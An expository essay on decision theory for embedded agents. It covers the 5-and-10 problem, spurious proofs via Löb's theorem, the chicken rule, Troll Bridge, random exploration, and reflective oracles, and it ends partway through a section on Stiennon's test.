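For one simple agent that uses logic instead of probability, there is a proof of failure. The agent and its world are the pair of programs from *Embedded Agency* that refer to each other:

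```
A():                                  # the agent
    spend a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form
        "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y"
        where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10
    if the search finds one with x > y:   return 5
    otherwise:                            return 10

U():                                  # the world
    if A() = 10:   return 10
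    if A() = 5:    return 5
```

Here A() = 5 means the agent takes the $5 note, and U() is the money it gets. The proofs use a formal system such as Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Such a system can also describe programs and proofs by coding them as numbers.

If the search is long enough, the agent takes the $5, even though anyone who reads U can see that the $5 note pays 5 and the $10 note pays 10. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 explains why the search finds a proof with x > y.

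### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem states that if a formal system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", then it can prove P. This is surprising because one would expect a good system to be able to prove the first statement about any sentence, even a false one. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) illustrates this with the Riemann Hypothesis, an unproved conjecture in mathematics. If a system could prove "if the Riemann Hypothesis has a proof, then it is true", it could also prove the hypothesis itself, so if the hypothesis were false, the system would have proved something false.

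The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself, which a programmer would build much like a quine. Suppose the system can prove "if P has a proof, then P".

```
Let L be the sentence "if L has a proof, then P".

1. If L has a proof, then "L has a proof" has one too.   (the system can check proofs)
2. If L has a proof, then P has a proof.                 (combining L with line 1)
3. If P has a proof, then P.                             (the assumption)
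4. If L has a proof, then P.                             (from 2 and 3)
5. L has a proof.                                        (line 4 is L, and we have proved it)
6. P.                                                    (from 4 and 5)
```

The theorem matters beyond arithmetic because, besides self-reference, the argument for it needs only a few basic abilities, such as combining two proofs into one and recognising that a proof exists. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief also have these abilities, and that they become inconsistent when they can express self-referential sentences.

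### How the agent proves that the $10 is worthless

Let S be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0". The agent's formal system can reason as follows:

```
1. Suppose S has a proof.
2. Then the agent's search finds a proof with x > y.     (in S, x = 5 and y = 0)
3. So A() = 5.                                           (the agent's code)
4. So U() = 5, and the first half of S is true.          (the world's code)
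5. A() = 10 is false, so the second half of S is true.   (a false "if" implies anything)
6. So S is true.
7. So if S has a proof, then S is true.                  (from 1 to 6)
8. So S has a proof.                                     (Löb's theorem)
9. So the agent finds a proof with x > y and takes the $5.
```

Line 5 treats the second half of S the way elementary logic treats a statement about butter nobody heated. The agent has proved that taking the $10 would get it nothing, so it takes the $5, which makes what it proved true. *Embedded Agency* calls this a spurious proof. More generally, a *spurious counterfactual* is a statement of the form "if I did this, that would follow" that seems false but counts as true only because the agent doesn't do it.

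The same argument doesn't show that the agent takes the $10. The agent takes the $5 if it finds a proof that the $5 is better, but it takes the $10 only if it finds no such proof. Let S′ be the sentence "if A() = 10 then U() = 10, and if A() = 5 then U() = 0", and suppose S′ has a proof. That proof rules out a proof of S only if the formal system is consistent, and by a theorem of Kurt Gödel, a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. So the system can't get from "S′ has a proof" to "the agent takes the $10" in this way. Eigil Rischel raised the $10 version of the argument in the comments on *Decision Theory*, an online version of the same part of *Embedded Agency*, and then found where it breaks down. Abram Demski, who wrote *Embedded Agency* with Scott Garrabrant, confirmed that the asymmetry comes from the agent's code. If the code swapped the roles of the $5 and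 the $10, the argument would make the agent take the $10.

### What the derivation needs from the search

Line 2 is the step most open to doubt. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that a proof can exist without the agent acting on it. An agent that stops at the first proof that one note is better might find a proof favouring the $10 first. To reach line 3, the system would have to show that this doesn't happen. The objection holds for that kind of agent, but the program above doesn't stop at a proof favouring the $10, so it only needs enough time to reach one favouring the $5.

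The essay anticipates this objection, saying that an agent built to look for one particular conclusion isn't very interesting. When another reader complained that the program was never meant to compute argmax, Demski answered that someone unfamiliar with spurious proofs could write such a program by accident, and that someone had seriously proposed something like it.

An agent that treats both notes alike can also fail. In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) studies an agent that uses a version of updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed and which is related to functional decision theory. For each action, the agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one for which it can prove "if I take this action, I get this payoff". It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. The agent knows its search order and, by assumption,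 can find out whether any given sentence has a proof.

He proves that this agent's choice depends only on the true payoffs and on the first payoff it tests for each action. In the two-note case, if ties go to the $10, it takes the $5 exactly when the first payoff it tests for the $10 is below 5 and also below the first payoff it tests for the $5:

| First payoff tested for the $5 | First payoff tested for the $10 | Note taken |
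|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | $5 |
| 10 | 0 | $5 |
| 0 | 0 | $10 |
| 5 | 10 | $10 |

Suppose the agent in the top row could prove that it won't take the $10. Any payoff would then provably follow from taking it, so the agent would record the first one it tests, which is 0. It would record 5 for the $5 note and take that note. So if "I won't take the $10" has a proof, it is true, and by Löb's theorem it has a proof. When both searches start at 0, the agent instead proves that it won't take the $5. It correctly takes the $10, but still wrongly records 0 for the $5.

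### How long the proofs are

Löb's theorem shows that a proof exists but doesn't limit its length, while a real search has to end. Critch therefore proves a version for proofs of limited length. Let p(k) be a statement about a program whose search limit is k. Suppose the system can prove, for every k, that if p(k) has a proof shorter than a certain length, then p(k) is true. If that length grows fast enough with k, the system can prove p(k) for every k above some threshold. For the two-note agent, this suggests that a very short search finds nothing, so the agent takes the $10 by default, while a long enough search leads it to take the $5.

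Critch uses the theorem to show that self-fulfilling proofs can also be useful. He considers two programs that can read each other's code and play a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the twin dilemma. Each one cooperates if it finds a proof, within its limit, that the other will cooperate, and defects otherwise. With a large enough limit, both programs find a proof and cooperate, so each gets 2 instead of 1. This is surprising because the programs seem bound to wait for each other until their searches run out, and Critch reports that all the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had seen face the question got it wrong at first. The programs prove a sentence about what they actually do, whereas the two-note agent goes wrong because it relies on a sentence about something it doesn't do.

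An agent may still be misled by a spurious proof if it looks for short proofs first and acts on the first comparison it finds. This method works in the simple world above, because a few lines of code show that the $10 pays 10. But *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* shows that it can fail if the world runs a long calculation before paying out the 10. The proof that the $10 pays 10 must then cover the whole calculation, while the spurious proof can leave it out because it depends on the agent not taking the $10. The spurious proof therefore stays about the same length and may be found first. Garrabrant also informally conjectured that proof length could help identify the right counterfactuals, but *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a counterexample.

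Checking the proofs more carefully doesn't help either. In the main example of *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, one program supplies a proof, and the agent acts on it only after checking that it is valid. That program can still get the agent to take the worse action, because the spurious proof is valid.

### Why more thought or evidence doesn't help

If the agent keeps thinking after it has proved S, it can use the world's code to prove "if A() = 10 then U() = 10". It has already proved "if A() = 10 then U() = 0". These two sentences are consistent, and together they imply only that the agent doesn't take the $10, which is true. More thought doesn't reveal an error in the proof because there isn't one. The mistake is in the agent's design, which uses a logical "if" as a what-if.

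Evidence doesn't correct the agent either. The agent takes the $5 and gets 5, as the first half of S predicts, and it never tests the second half, which is about an action it doesn't take. Doubts about the situation may not help much. *Embedded Agency* notes that if the agent is only 95% sure it faces this choice, the same proof can often work within that 95%.

Benson-Tilsen observes that for an agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs, spurious counterfactuals become the earlier problem of conditioning on something with probability 0. Such an agent can keep a bad conditional probability because it never takes the action that would test it. An agent that searches for proofs is worse off in one respect, because finding the spurious proof causes it to make the choice that makes the proof's conclusion true.

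### People take the $10

Konstantin Surkov objected that people also reason about their own actions, yet they easily take the $10. He asked which part of human decision-making can't be formalised. Demski replied that imagining the other choice is easy for someone who can separate themselves from the world and think only about external results, such as having $5. It is harder when they also think about themselves, because they know they wouldn't take the $5. They might conclude that they would have to be blind to do it. This conclusion does no harm because they are taking the $10 anyway. But a formal agent can keep choosing the $5 because it makes equally absurd predictions about what would happen if it took the $10.

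I think this explains why people's success doesn't make the problem go away. A person can have a ridiculous what-if about the $5 and still choose well, so choosing well doesn't show that their what-ifs are sound. But the reply doesn't explain why people end up with the $10. A dualist agent separates itself from the world, and Demski agrees that an agent that ignored its own source code would get this case right. He wants to know how an agent can choose well without a built-in boundary between itself and the world.

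People don't ignore themselves completely, either. Another commenter imagines someone deciding at 10 p.m. when to sleep, with a report due at 10 the next morning. This person has to consider that they will think less clearly at 1 a.m., so they use a self-model to predict how tired they will be, but not to work out what they are about to decide. Ian Televan described his own reasoning as "selectively blind" in this way, because he imagines choosing the worse option and doesn't notice that he never would. Demski thought many people would recognise this, and said the problem is to formalise the blindness so that it reliably gives good results. Overlooking its own program is enough for an agent choosing between two notes on a table, but in the twin dilemma it also makes the agent overlook why its twin will do the same as it does.

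## Ways to keep the agent from knowing its choice in advance

An agent that overlooks its own program chooses well between two notes on a table but does badly against its twin. A designer might therefore want the agent to keep its self-model and lack only advance knowledge of its present choice. Some philosophers hold that an agent shouldn't have beliefs about what it will choose while it is deliberating. Researchers in agent foundations have tried to build agents that can't learn their choice in advance, or that can know it without harm.

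### Allowing no probabilities for one's own present acts

An evidential agent that is certain it won't take the $10 divides zero by zero when it scores that act. The designer can avoid this by having the agent store what it expects from each act without assigning a probability to the act itself.

Wolfgang Spohn defended this gap in 1977, and Isaac Levi later gave the view its slogan, "deliberation crowds out prediction". In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz distinguishes a weak thesis, that a deliberating agent doesn't give any of its options a probability of exactly 0 or 1, from a strong thesis, that it gives them no probabilities at all. In *Can Free Choice Be Known?*, the economist Itzhak Gilboa reaches a similar view by re-examining the argument that identical rational players should cooperate in the twin dilemma. He suggests that, whether or not the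 argument is right, it points to a possible inconsistency in standard models of knowledge and decision, and that these models should therefore not assume that an agent knows its own choice.

Spohn's simplest argument is that an agent doesn't need probabilities for its own acts in order to choose. It considers what would follow from each act and how much it would like the result, then takes the act whose result it likes best, however probable that act was. The argmax loop supports this, since no line of it needs the probability that the agent will take the $5.

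His other argument concerns bets. We can usually measure a probability by the price somebody will pay for a bet. If an agent thinks 90 is a fair price for a bet that pays 200 when it rains, it gives rain a probability of 90/200 = 0.45. Now let the bet be on the agent's own act. Suppose it prefers act B to act A, and would need a gain of more than 4 to switch. Rabinowicz compares two bets on A:

| Price | Payment if the agent does A | Price ÷ payment | Gain | Result |
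|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 2/3 | 5 | The agent takes the bet and does A |
| 4 | 6 | 2/3 | 2 | The agent refuses the bet and does B |

If the agent had a probability for A, the ratio of price to payment should decide whether a bet is attractive. But the ratio is the same in both rows, and only the gain affects the bet's appeal. Spohn concludes that an agent has no betting rate for its own act, and so no probability for it.

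Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, uses bets differently. Suppose somebody offers the agent a ticket that pays $1 if it takes the $10. The agent can buy the ticket and then take the $10, so any price up to $1 is acceptable. If the agent's fair price for the ticket measures its probability of taking the $10, it is certain that it will do so. But Levi also holds that an act the agent is certain it won't perform isn't an option for it. Taking the $10 is then its only option, and the rule "take the best option" rules nothing out. Levi thinks a theory of choice has to rule something out at least sometimes, so he denies that the agent has the probability that led to this result.

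Rabinowicz replies that Levi has priced buying the ticket and taking the $10 as a package. An agent that might not take the $10 shouldn't pay $1 for the ticket, just as a driver behind a slow truck shouldn't accelerate if she might not change lanes. Levi answers that the agent in his example controls both the purchase and the act, so it doesn't doubt that it will take the $10. This seems right about his example, but it assumes the agent knows it will carry out whatever package it chooses.

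The weaker point in both betting arguments is the assumption that a fair price always measures a probability. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would lie awake worrying, and his confidence would drop. The bet would affect whether he falls asleep, but that doesn't show that he had no probability for falling asleep before anybody offered the bet.

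Rabinowicz describes a deal that could reveal an agent's probability for its own act. The agent agrees to a price for a bet before it learns whether it must buy or sell, with no idea which is more likely. The deal gives it no reason to favour either act. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.7 to taking the $10, and the bet pays $1 if it does. At a price of 60 cents, it expects to gain 10 cents by buying and lose 10 cents by selling. An agent that guards against the worse case will accept only a price of 70 cents, which matches its probability. Rabinowicz admits that such complete uncertainty about buying or selling is very rare, so the deal works better as a definition of the probability than as a test for it.

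Levi conceded that an agent can coherently assign probabilities to its options, but called these probabilities a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation. Rabinowicz thinks they have some use, because an agent can save time by giving less thought to options it is unlikely to take. They also help to describe the man in Damascus, who grows less willing to stay as he becomes more confident that he will. Hájek points to the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who models deliberation as the repeated revision of such probabilities.

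The philosopher James Joyce goes further, holding that deliberating agents need beliefs about their own decisions and that these beliefs tend to be self-fulfilling. Hájek draws on Joyce to argue that the agent has better evidence about its act than any onlooker, since it knows its own inclinations. That is a good reason to reject the strong thesis for people, but it is less reassuring to a designer, because the belief "I will take the $5" can be self-fulfilling just as "I will take the $10" can.

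### What else the agent must not know

The gap can't stay where the designer puts it. Let E be any event whose probability depends on whether the agent performs the act. Rabinowicz notes that the rules of probability then give:

```
P(act) = [ P(E) − P(E | not act) ] / [ P(E | act) − P(E | not act) ]
```

Suppose the opponent in the prisoner's dilemma does what the agent does 80% of the time. If the agent gives a probability of 0.56 to the opponent cooperating, its own probability of cooperating must be (0.56 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.6. So an agent that is to have no probability for its own act must have none for the opponent's act either. Hájek lists many such cases. In one, someone choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq can't say how likely their wife is to worry, because she will worry only if they choose Iraq.

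For a causal agent, this removes q, its probability that the twin cooperates. The agent can still rank the acts, since defecting scores 1 more whatever q is. But in the Death in Damascus problem, it needs p, the probability that Death is waiting in Damascus, to rank them, and p is removed as well. Levi accepts such consequences. He argues that predicaments such as Newcomb's problem are not proper decision problems, because stating them in full requires assigning probabilities to the agent's own options. A designer whose machine will meet copies of itself can't dismiss those situations so easily.

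The philosopher Haim Gaifman supports a similar restriction without relying on bets. In *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice* (1999), he imagines that Adam may take either one box containing $10 or two boxes containing $20 in all. A trustworthy man promises Adam another $100 if he chooses irrationally. Taking one box looks irrational, so it should earn the bonus. But if Adam expects the bonus, taking one box is rational and earns nothing extra. The same problem arises if he then takes both boxes in the hope of being irrational. Gaifman compares this with the sentence "this sentence is false". He proposes a principle that keeps such loops out of deliberation, so Adam should disregard the promise and take the $20. He says the principle implies the rules that Levi and Spohn proposed about predicting one's own choices.

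Other philosophers think a complete ban goes too far. Stephen White, in *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020), finds that the arguments against self-prediction limit its use in deliberation but don't forbid it. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, a draft paper for the Aristotelian Society, argues that even certainty about a decision need not interfere with making it. In one of her examples, a trusted friend tells you that you will decide to adopt a child, and you believe it. You still have to work through the reasons and decide. As you come to see the reasons, you grow more confident in your friend's prediction.

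Hieronymi distinguishes being certain of an outcome from being unable to affect it. A patient may have a 30% chance of developing an illness that none of their decisions can influence. The outcome is uncertain, but deciding about it would be pointless. By contrast, someone can be certain they will take a job even though the outcome still depends on their decision. On her account, a problem arises only when you predict you will do something other than what you think you should do, as Professor Procrastinate does.

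An agent stuck on the $5 would pass this test. It predicts that it will take the $5, and its own scores favor the $5, so it notices no conflict. Hieronymi's cases avoid this problem because evidence about what you will do is separate from the reasons for doing it. The friend's prediction doesn't change the reasons for or against adopting. Similarly, certainty is harmless to a machine as long as SCORE gives the $10 the same value whatever the agent predicts about itself.

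Even if a programmer chooses the ban and leaves A(x) = a* out of the agent's list of beliefs, an agent that can reason about programs may still prove that sentence, because it is a fact of arithmetic.

### The chicken rule

An agent can keep itself from proving its choice in advance by following the *chicken rule*. It first looks for proofs that it won't perform some action. If it finds one, it performs that action. Otherwise, it compares its options.

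```
A():
    for each action b:
        if a search finds a proof of "A() ≠ b":   return b
    compare the actions by searching for proofs about their payoffs
```

Vladimir Nesov, in the comments on *Decision Theory*, described this as playing chicken with the universe. Another commenter objected that no program can act against its own algorithm. Nesov answered that the algorithm can contain any table that matches predictions to actions, including one that always selects the opposite of the predicted action. With that table, the part of the program that makes predictions will fail to produce one.

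The following argument shows why. It assumes that the searches have a limit, so that every run of A is finite.

```
1. Suppose the search finds a proof of "A() ≠ b", and b is the first such action.
2. Then A returns b.                                     (the chicken rule)
3. The system can check this finite run step by step,
   so it can also prove "A() = b".
4. So the system proves two contradictory sentences.
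5. So if the system is consistent, the search finds no proof of "A() ≠ b".
```

If the system is consistent, therefore, the agent never has to take an action, such as stepping off a cliff, to refute a proof that it won't, because its search never finds such a proof. Line 3 also shows the limit of this result. A longer proof of what A does exists, because somebody can write down the whole run, but A can't reach that proof before it acts.

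In the two-note case, the chicken rule is enough to remove the spurious proof that misled the earlier agent. Suppose the comparison found a proof of "if A() = 10 then U() = 0". The code of the world gives a short proof of "if A() = 10 then U() = 10", and together these prove that A() isn't 10. If the chicken rule's search has a slightly higher limit than the comparison, it would already have found that combined proof, but a consistent system has no such proof. So every payoff the comparison proves is correct. Given enough time, it proves the payoffs of both actions, and the agent takes the $10.

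The guarantee depends on a thorough search. Scott Garrabrant warned in the same comments that researchers developed the rule for systems that accept every consequence of what they have proved. A reasoner that produces theorems at random might prove "I take the $5, and 1 + 1 = 2" without proving "I take the $5". The rule wouldn't apply to the longer sentence, so the agent could use that sentence to complete the argument from Löb's theorem.

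Amanda Askell considers a related limit on outside observers in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019). If a man looks at any prediction of his act and does the opposite, even someone with full information about him can't show him a correct prediction, although he uses no randomness. An observer can avoid this problem by keeping the prediction private. An agent with the chicken rule is like this man, except that it makes the prediction itself.

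### Troll Bridge

The rule keeps the agent from proving what it won't do, but the agent can still draw conclusions about itself when it supposes that it acts. Abram Demski's Troll Bridge problem depends on such a conclusion. An agent can stay where it is and get 0, or cross a bridge and get 10. If the agent crosses and its formal system is inconsistent, a troll destroys the bridge and the agent gets −10.

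Suppose the agent uses the chicken rule. When the rule doesn't apply, the agent stays if it can prove that crossing leads to −10, and otherwise it crosses. Its searches are long enough to find the proofs below.

```
Let T be the sentence "if A() = cross then U() = −10".

1. Suppose T has a proof, and suppose A crosses.
2. A would have found the proof of T and stayed,
   unless the chicken rule had applied first.
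3. So A found a proof of "A() ≠ cross" and crossed because of it.
4. The system can check the run and prove "A() = cross".
5. So the system is inconsistent, the troll destroys the bridge, and U() = −10.
6. So if T has a proof, T is true.                       (from 1 to 5)
7. So T has a proof.                                     (Löb's theorem)
8. So an agent with a consistent system finds it and stays.
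```

The agent gets 0, although its system is consistent and the bridge would have held. The chicken rule worked as intended, since the agent never proved that it would stay. The argument even depends on the rule, because line 3 uses it to explain why the agent might cross in spite of T.

Crossing a bridge can't make the axioms of arithmetic inconsistent, even if T is true and crossing would have been a sign of broken reasoning. An agent that refuses to cross on these grounds is like the homeowner who pays the blackmailer because refusing would have been a sign of termites. Suppose instead that an agent is 99.9% sure of its axioms and scores crossing by an intervention that leaves arithmetic alone. It gets 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 10 = 9.98 and crosses. Troll Bridge is therefore a reason not to use a logical "if" as a what-if, even when the agent can't foresee its choice.

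### Exploring at random

An agent that uses probabilities can protect itself by occasionally choosing at random among all its available acts. No act then has probability zero, so every conditional expectation is defined. This exploration also produces evidence, so an agent that wrongly thinks the $10 note is worthless will eventually pick it up and find that it isn't.

The evidence can still mislead, because a random act may have different results from a deliberate one. Suppose a partner on the far side of a bridge pays the agent 100 for crossing on purpose and nothing for crossing at random. Staying pays 1. In 2% of rounds, a random device chooses between crossing and staying with equal probability. In the other rounds, the agent takes the action with the higher average payoff so far.

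| What the agent does on purpose | Average from crossing | Average from staying | Which looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 1 | Stay |
| Cross | about 99 | 1 | Cross |

An agent that begins by staying crosses only at random, in 1% of rounds. After 10,000 rounds, it has crossed about 100 times and earned nothing each time. Its average payoff of zero is accurate for those crossings, but it keeps earning about 1 a round when it could earn about 98. Further exploration only makes it more confident that crossing pays nothing.

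If the agent keeps separate averages for random and deliberate crossings, the average for deliberate crossings is again zero divided by zero, because its record contains none. The designer could give the agent a high starting estimate for deliberate crossing, which would make it try once and learn what happens. But the starting estimate would then have solved the problem without any help from the 100 random crossings.

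In a game that Garrabrant describes, exploration can make an agent keep switching between heads and tails. The agent and an opponent each pick a side, and the agent wins if they match. The opponent knows how likely the agent is to pick heads, but not its actual pick. It picks heads if that probability is below one half, and tails otherwise. An agent that picks tails 99% of the time loses with tails and wins every time it explores heads. If it switches to heads, the opponent switches to tails, and heads always loses. The average payoff the agent has learned for each side stops being accurate once the agent acts on it. The agent would do best by picking each side half the time, which wins half the rounds.

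Some actions also leave no chance to try again. An agent with a 1% chance each day of shutting itself off at random has about a 63% chance of doing so within 100 days. Garrabrant considers an agent that almost never explores but learns, without the risk, by simulating worlds in which its random device gave a different result. However, this agent has to assume that its surroundings don't respond to what it does in the simulated worlds, and a predictor who simulates the agent may respond to it.

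A commenter proposed giving the agent a chance of exploring that is smaller than any positive number, so that it never actually explores but also never divides by zero. Garrabrant replied that conditioning on such a chance amounts to changing the act from outside, which is the causal theorist's intervention. He added a case in which twins each choose between the $5 and the $10 and get nothing if their choices differ. The agent disregards any proof about its own act, because there is always a chance that it does otherwise. But it can still prove that its twin takes the $5, and therefore that taking the $10 would earn it nothing. The commenter answered that the twin has the same tiny chance, which blocks this proof. That works if the designer has put the chance into every copy in the agent's world model, which requires already knowing where the copies are.

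### Predictors that can't see the exploration

The partner at the bridge could tell a random act from a deliberate one. A different error occurs when a predictor can't foresee random acts. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem knows the agent's program but not its random device, and the agent normally takes one box, so the predictor puts in the million. When the agent takes both boxes at random, it gets $1,001,000, so it learns that two boxes are better and switches. The predictor then stops putting in the million. Now taking one box at random earns nothing and taking both earns $1,000, so the agent never switches back.

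Nisan Stiennon discusses a remedy called early exploration in *An environment for studying counterfactuals*. It uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and improves them as it runs longer. An early stage of the inductor determines whether the agent explores. A predictor with modest computing power may be able to run the calculation that far and so predict exploratory acts too. In that case, taking one box earns the million even when the agent is exploring. But by the time the agent chooses, later stages of the inductor have determined whether it is exploring. If it isn't, they give the rejected act a negligible probability, and the original problem returns.

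Stiennon designed a test that isolates this difficulty. The agent receives accurate probabilities for everything in its situation, including its own behaviour, and an observation that may reveal whether it will explore. It must say what would happen if each act were taken. The environment then usually carries out the act that scores best by those statements, but occasionally carries out an exploratory one. Stiennon judges the agent by how much it earns and by whether its statement about the act that took place was accurate.

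Suppose the $10 note is forged in 40% of rounds, and the observation shows both whether it is forged and whether the agent will explore. An agent that ignores the observation can condition on either act. It values the $10 note at 0.6 × 10 = 6, so it always takes that note when it isn't exploring and averages 6 in those rounds. If it used the observation, it could take the $5 note whenever the $10 note is forged and average 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8. But once it learns that it won't explore, one of the two acts has probability zero, so it can't condition on that act. The programmer could tell it to use only the information about the forgery, which works here because the two pieces of information are separate. If a single mark on the note revealed both, the agent couldn't use one and ignore the other.

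The accuracy test also fails to rule out an agent that expects nothing from a genuine $10 note and takes the $5, because the agent is right about what it gets. Only its low earnings count against it. One commenter called exploration a hack and thought an agent should instead rely on its natural uncertainty before it has finished thinking. Another pointed out that exploration makes sense over many rounds, when early acts yield information for later ones. That doesn't justify it when the agent chooses once and explores only to give its what-ifs a value.

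### Separating the deciding agent from the agent in the what-if

Shmi, a commenter on *Decision Theory*, suggested that an agent which knows its own act should think about somebody almost like itself, but different enough to act otherwise. Garrabrant agreed and asked how to do that. One answer comes from the forum proposal that used the professor and his car tires. The deciding agent imagines a new agent that has already committed to one act, and works out what happens to that agent. In code, the world becomes a function that takes a program as its input:

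```
U(agent):
    if agent() = 5:    return 5
    if agent() = 10:   return 10

A():
    for each action b:
        score[b] = U(the program "return b")
    return the b with the highest score[b]
```

The scores are 5 and 10, so A takes the $10. The program "return 5" does return 5, so no score depends on a false supposition about A, and Löb's theorem causes no trouble. A can be certain that it will take the $10 and still calculate correctly what the one-line program would get with the $5. This meets the condition that made certainty harmless in Hieronymi's examples, which neither a ban on probabilities nor random exploration meets.

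However, the one-line program is still the kind of stand-in that the exclusion proof required. The proposal gives a clean way to write it, but the notation doesn't specify where in the world the program goes, so the programmer still has to decide. In the twin dilemma, defecting scores higher if only the agent's machine runs the new program, and cooperating scores higher if both machines do, just as when the designer supposes different code.

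A stand-in can also differ from the agent in ways that other programs detect. Suppose an opponent in the prisoner's dilemma reads the agent's code and cooperates only if its cooperation makes the agent cooperate. The program "return cooperate" would cooperate in any case, so the opponent defects against it, and it defects against "return defect" too. Cooperating therefore scores 0 and defecting scores 1, so the agent defects, even if the opponent would have cooperated with a program whose choice depended on the opponent's.

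To deal with this, the proposal assumes that other agents don't distinguish a choice fixed in advance from one made by live deliberation. Its defender argues that agents have a reason to behave this way, because refusing to cooperate with committed cooperators discourages people from committing, but he admits that the assumption is quite restrictive. The partner at the far side of the bridge doesn't satisfy it if he treats a one-line program like a random device. He then pays nothing to a program that only returns "cross", so crossing scores 0 and the agent stays, although the partner would have paid 100 for a deliberate crossing.

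## World models that can include the agent consistently

A one-line stand-in lets an agent score a rejected action without assuming anything false about its own program. But the agent's world may contain copies of that program, or people who predict it, and the agent needs an accurate description of itself to work out what they will do. Its source code isn't enough, because the agent's choice depends on what its world model predicts, and the model has to predict that choice. If the agent is written carelessly, there may be no correct prediction for the model to make.

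### A program that does the opposite of its forecast

Suppose a device forecasts whether a program is more likely to output 1 or 0. A programmer can write a program T that uses a copy of its own source code to query the device about T, then outputs the opposite of the answer. A device that always gives the same answer about T is therefore always wrong about T.

Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, uses this program to explain reflective oracles, which Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein developed from ideas by Paul Christiano. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that programs can consult and that may answer questions no program could answer. A reflective oracle receives a program, an input and a number p, and says whether the program outputs 1 with probability above p. The program in the question may consult the same oracle. The oracle follows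 these rules:

```
if the program outputs 1 with probability above p:       answer 1
if the program outputs 0 with probability above 1 − p:   answer 0
otherwise:                                               give either answer, at random if necessary
```

For a program that always outputs something, the last line applies only when the probability that it outputs 1 is exactly p. Suppose T queries the oracle about its own output with p = 1/2, and the oracle returns 1 with probability r. T outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer, so it outputs 1 with probability 1 − r.

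```
r above 1/2:   T outputs 1 less than half the time, so the oracle must always answer 0, and r = 0
r below 1/2:   T outputs 1 more than half the time, so the oracle must always answer 1, and r = 1
r = 1/2:       T outputs 1 exactly half the time, so the oracle may answer at random
```

The first two lines contradict themselves, so r must be 1/2. T still outputs the opposite of the answer it gets, but this no longer makes the oracle wrong, because the question was about a probability, not T's next output. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that one oracle can follow these rules for every program at once.

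### Agents that can model one another

AIXI's world model is a weighted mixture of environments that programs can generate. AIXI isn't computable, so the mixture leaves out environments that contain another AIXI. This matters because the standard guarantee that a Bayesian learner will come to predict its surroundings applies only if the learner gives the true environment positive probability from the start, a condition game theorists call a *grain of truth*.

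Leike lets the programs in the mixture consult a reflective oracle, and proves that the agent that does best by this larger mixture is itself such a program. To compare two actions whose values lie between 0 and 1, the agent constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability

```
(value of the first action − value of the second action + 1) / 2
```

and asks the oracle whether this is above one half. Suppose taking the $5 note has value 0.5 and taking the $10 note has value 1. The probability is then (0.5 − 1 + 1) / 2 = 0.25, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent takes the $10. If the two values are equal, the probability is exactly one half, and the oracle may pick either action.

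Two of these agents can model each other. In the game of matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. The first player wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. If the first player showed heads more than half the time, the second would always show tails, and then the first would do better with tails. The only stable outcome is for both to show each side half the time. Both are then indifferent between heads and tails, and the oracle's random answers can supply the right mixture. Leike proves that in any situation that programs with the oracle can describe, there is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which each policy is a best response to the others, even after histories that never occur.

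A consistent set of predictions can still lead to a bad outcome. If two agents get nothing unless they take the same note, the oracle's answers may lead both to take the $5. Each agent is then doing the best it can given what the other does, and the oracle's answers still meet every requirement placed on them.

Like a dualist agent, this agent still treats its own action as an input to the world. In the what-if for a rejected action, the designer sets the action by hand, while other machines may run the agent's real program and get its real output. The what-if can therefore contain the agent anywhere except where it would control its own action. In the twin dilemma, setting the agent's action this way doesn't change the twin's, so both agents defect and get 1.

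The oracle's randomness doesn't invalidate the exclusion proof either. When the $10 scores higher, the oracle has to give the same answer every time, so the agent always takes the $10, and no accurate simulation shows it doing anything else. The real program could produce either action only at an exact tie, when both have the same expected reward.

### What the oracle costs

No program can compute a reflective oracle, but Leike shows that one is *limit computable*. This means that a program can produce a series of guesses that get arbitrarily close to the oracle's probabilities, although nobody can tell how close the latest guess is. The program lists all possible questions. At stage k, it guesses the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each of the first k questions, using multiples of 1/2^k. It then runs the programs in those questions for k steps and checks whether its guesses break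 a rule. If they do, it goes back and tries others; otherwise, it refines them at the next stage.

By this measure, the agent with the oracle is easier to approximate than the original AIXI. Leike proves that AIXI isn't limit computable, although agents that accept nearly optimal actions can be. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* counts the easier approximation as an advantage of reflective oracles, but describes the resulting agent's unbounded computing power as a serious limitation. Real machines have limited computing power, and a theory that ignores this limit doesn't explain how to allocate that power.

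### Keeping a conclusion and forgetting the evidence

A reflective oracle also helps with Nisan Stiennon's test, in which one mark on the $10 note could reveal both whether the note was forged and whether the agent would explore. The agent seemed unable to use the information about forgery without also using the information about exploration, which gave one of its actions probability zero.

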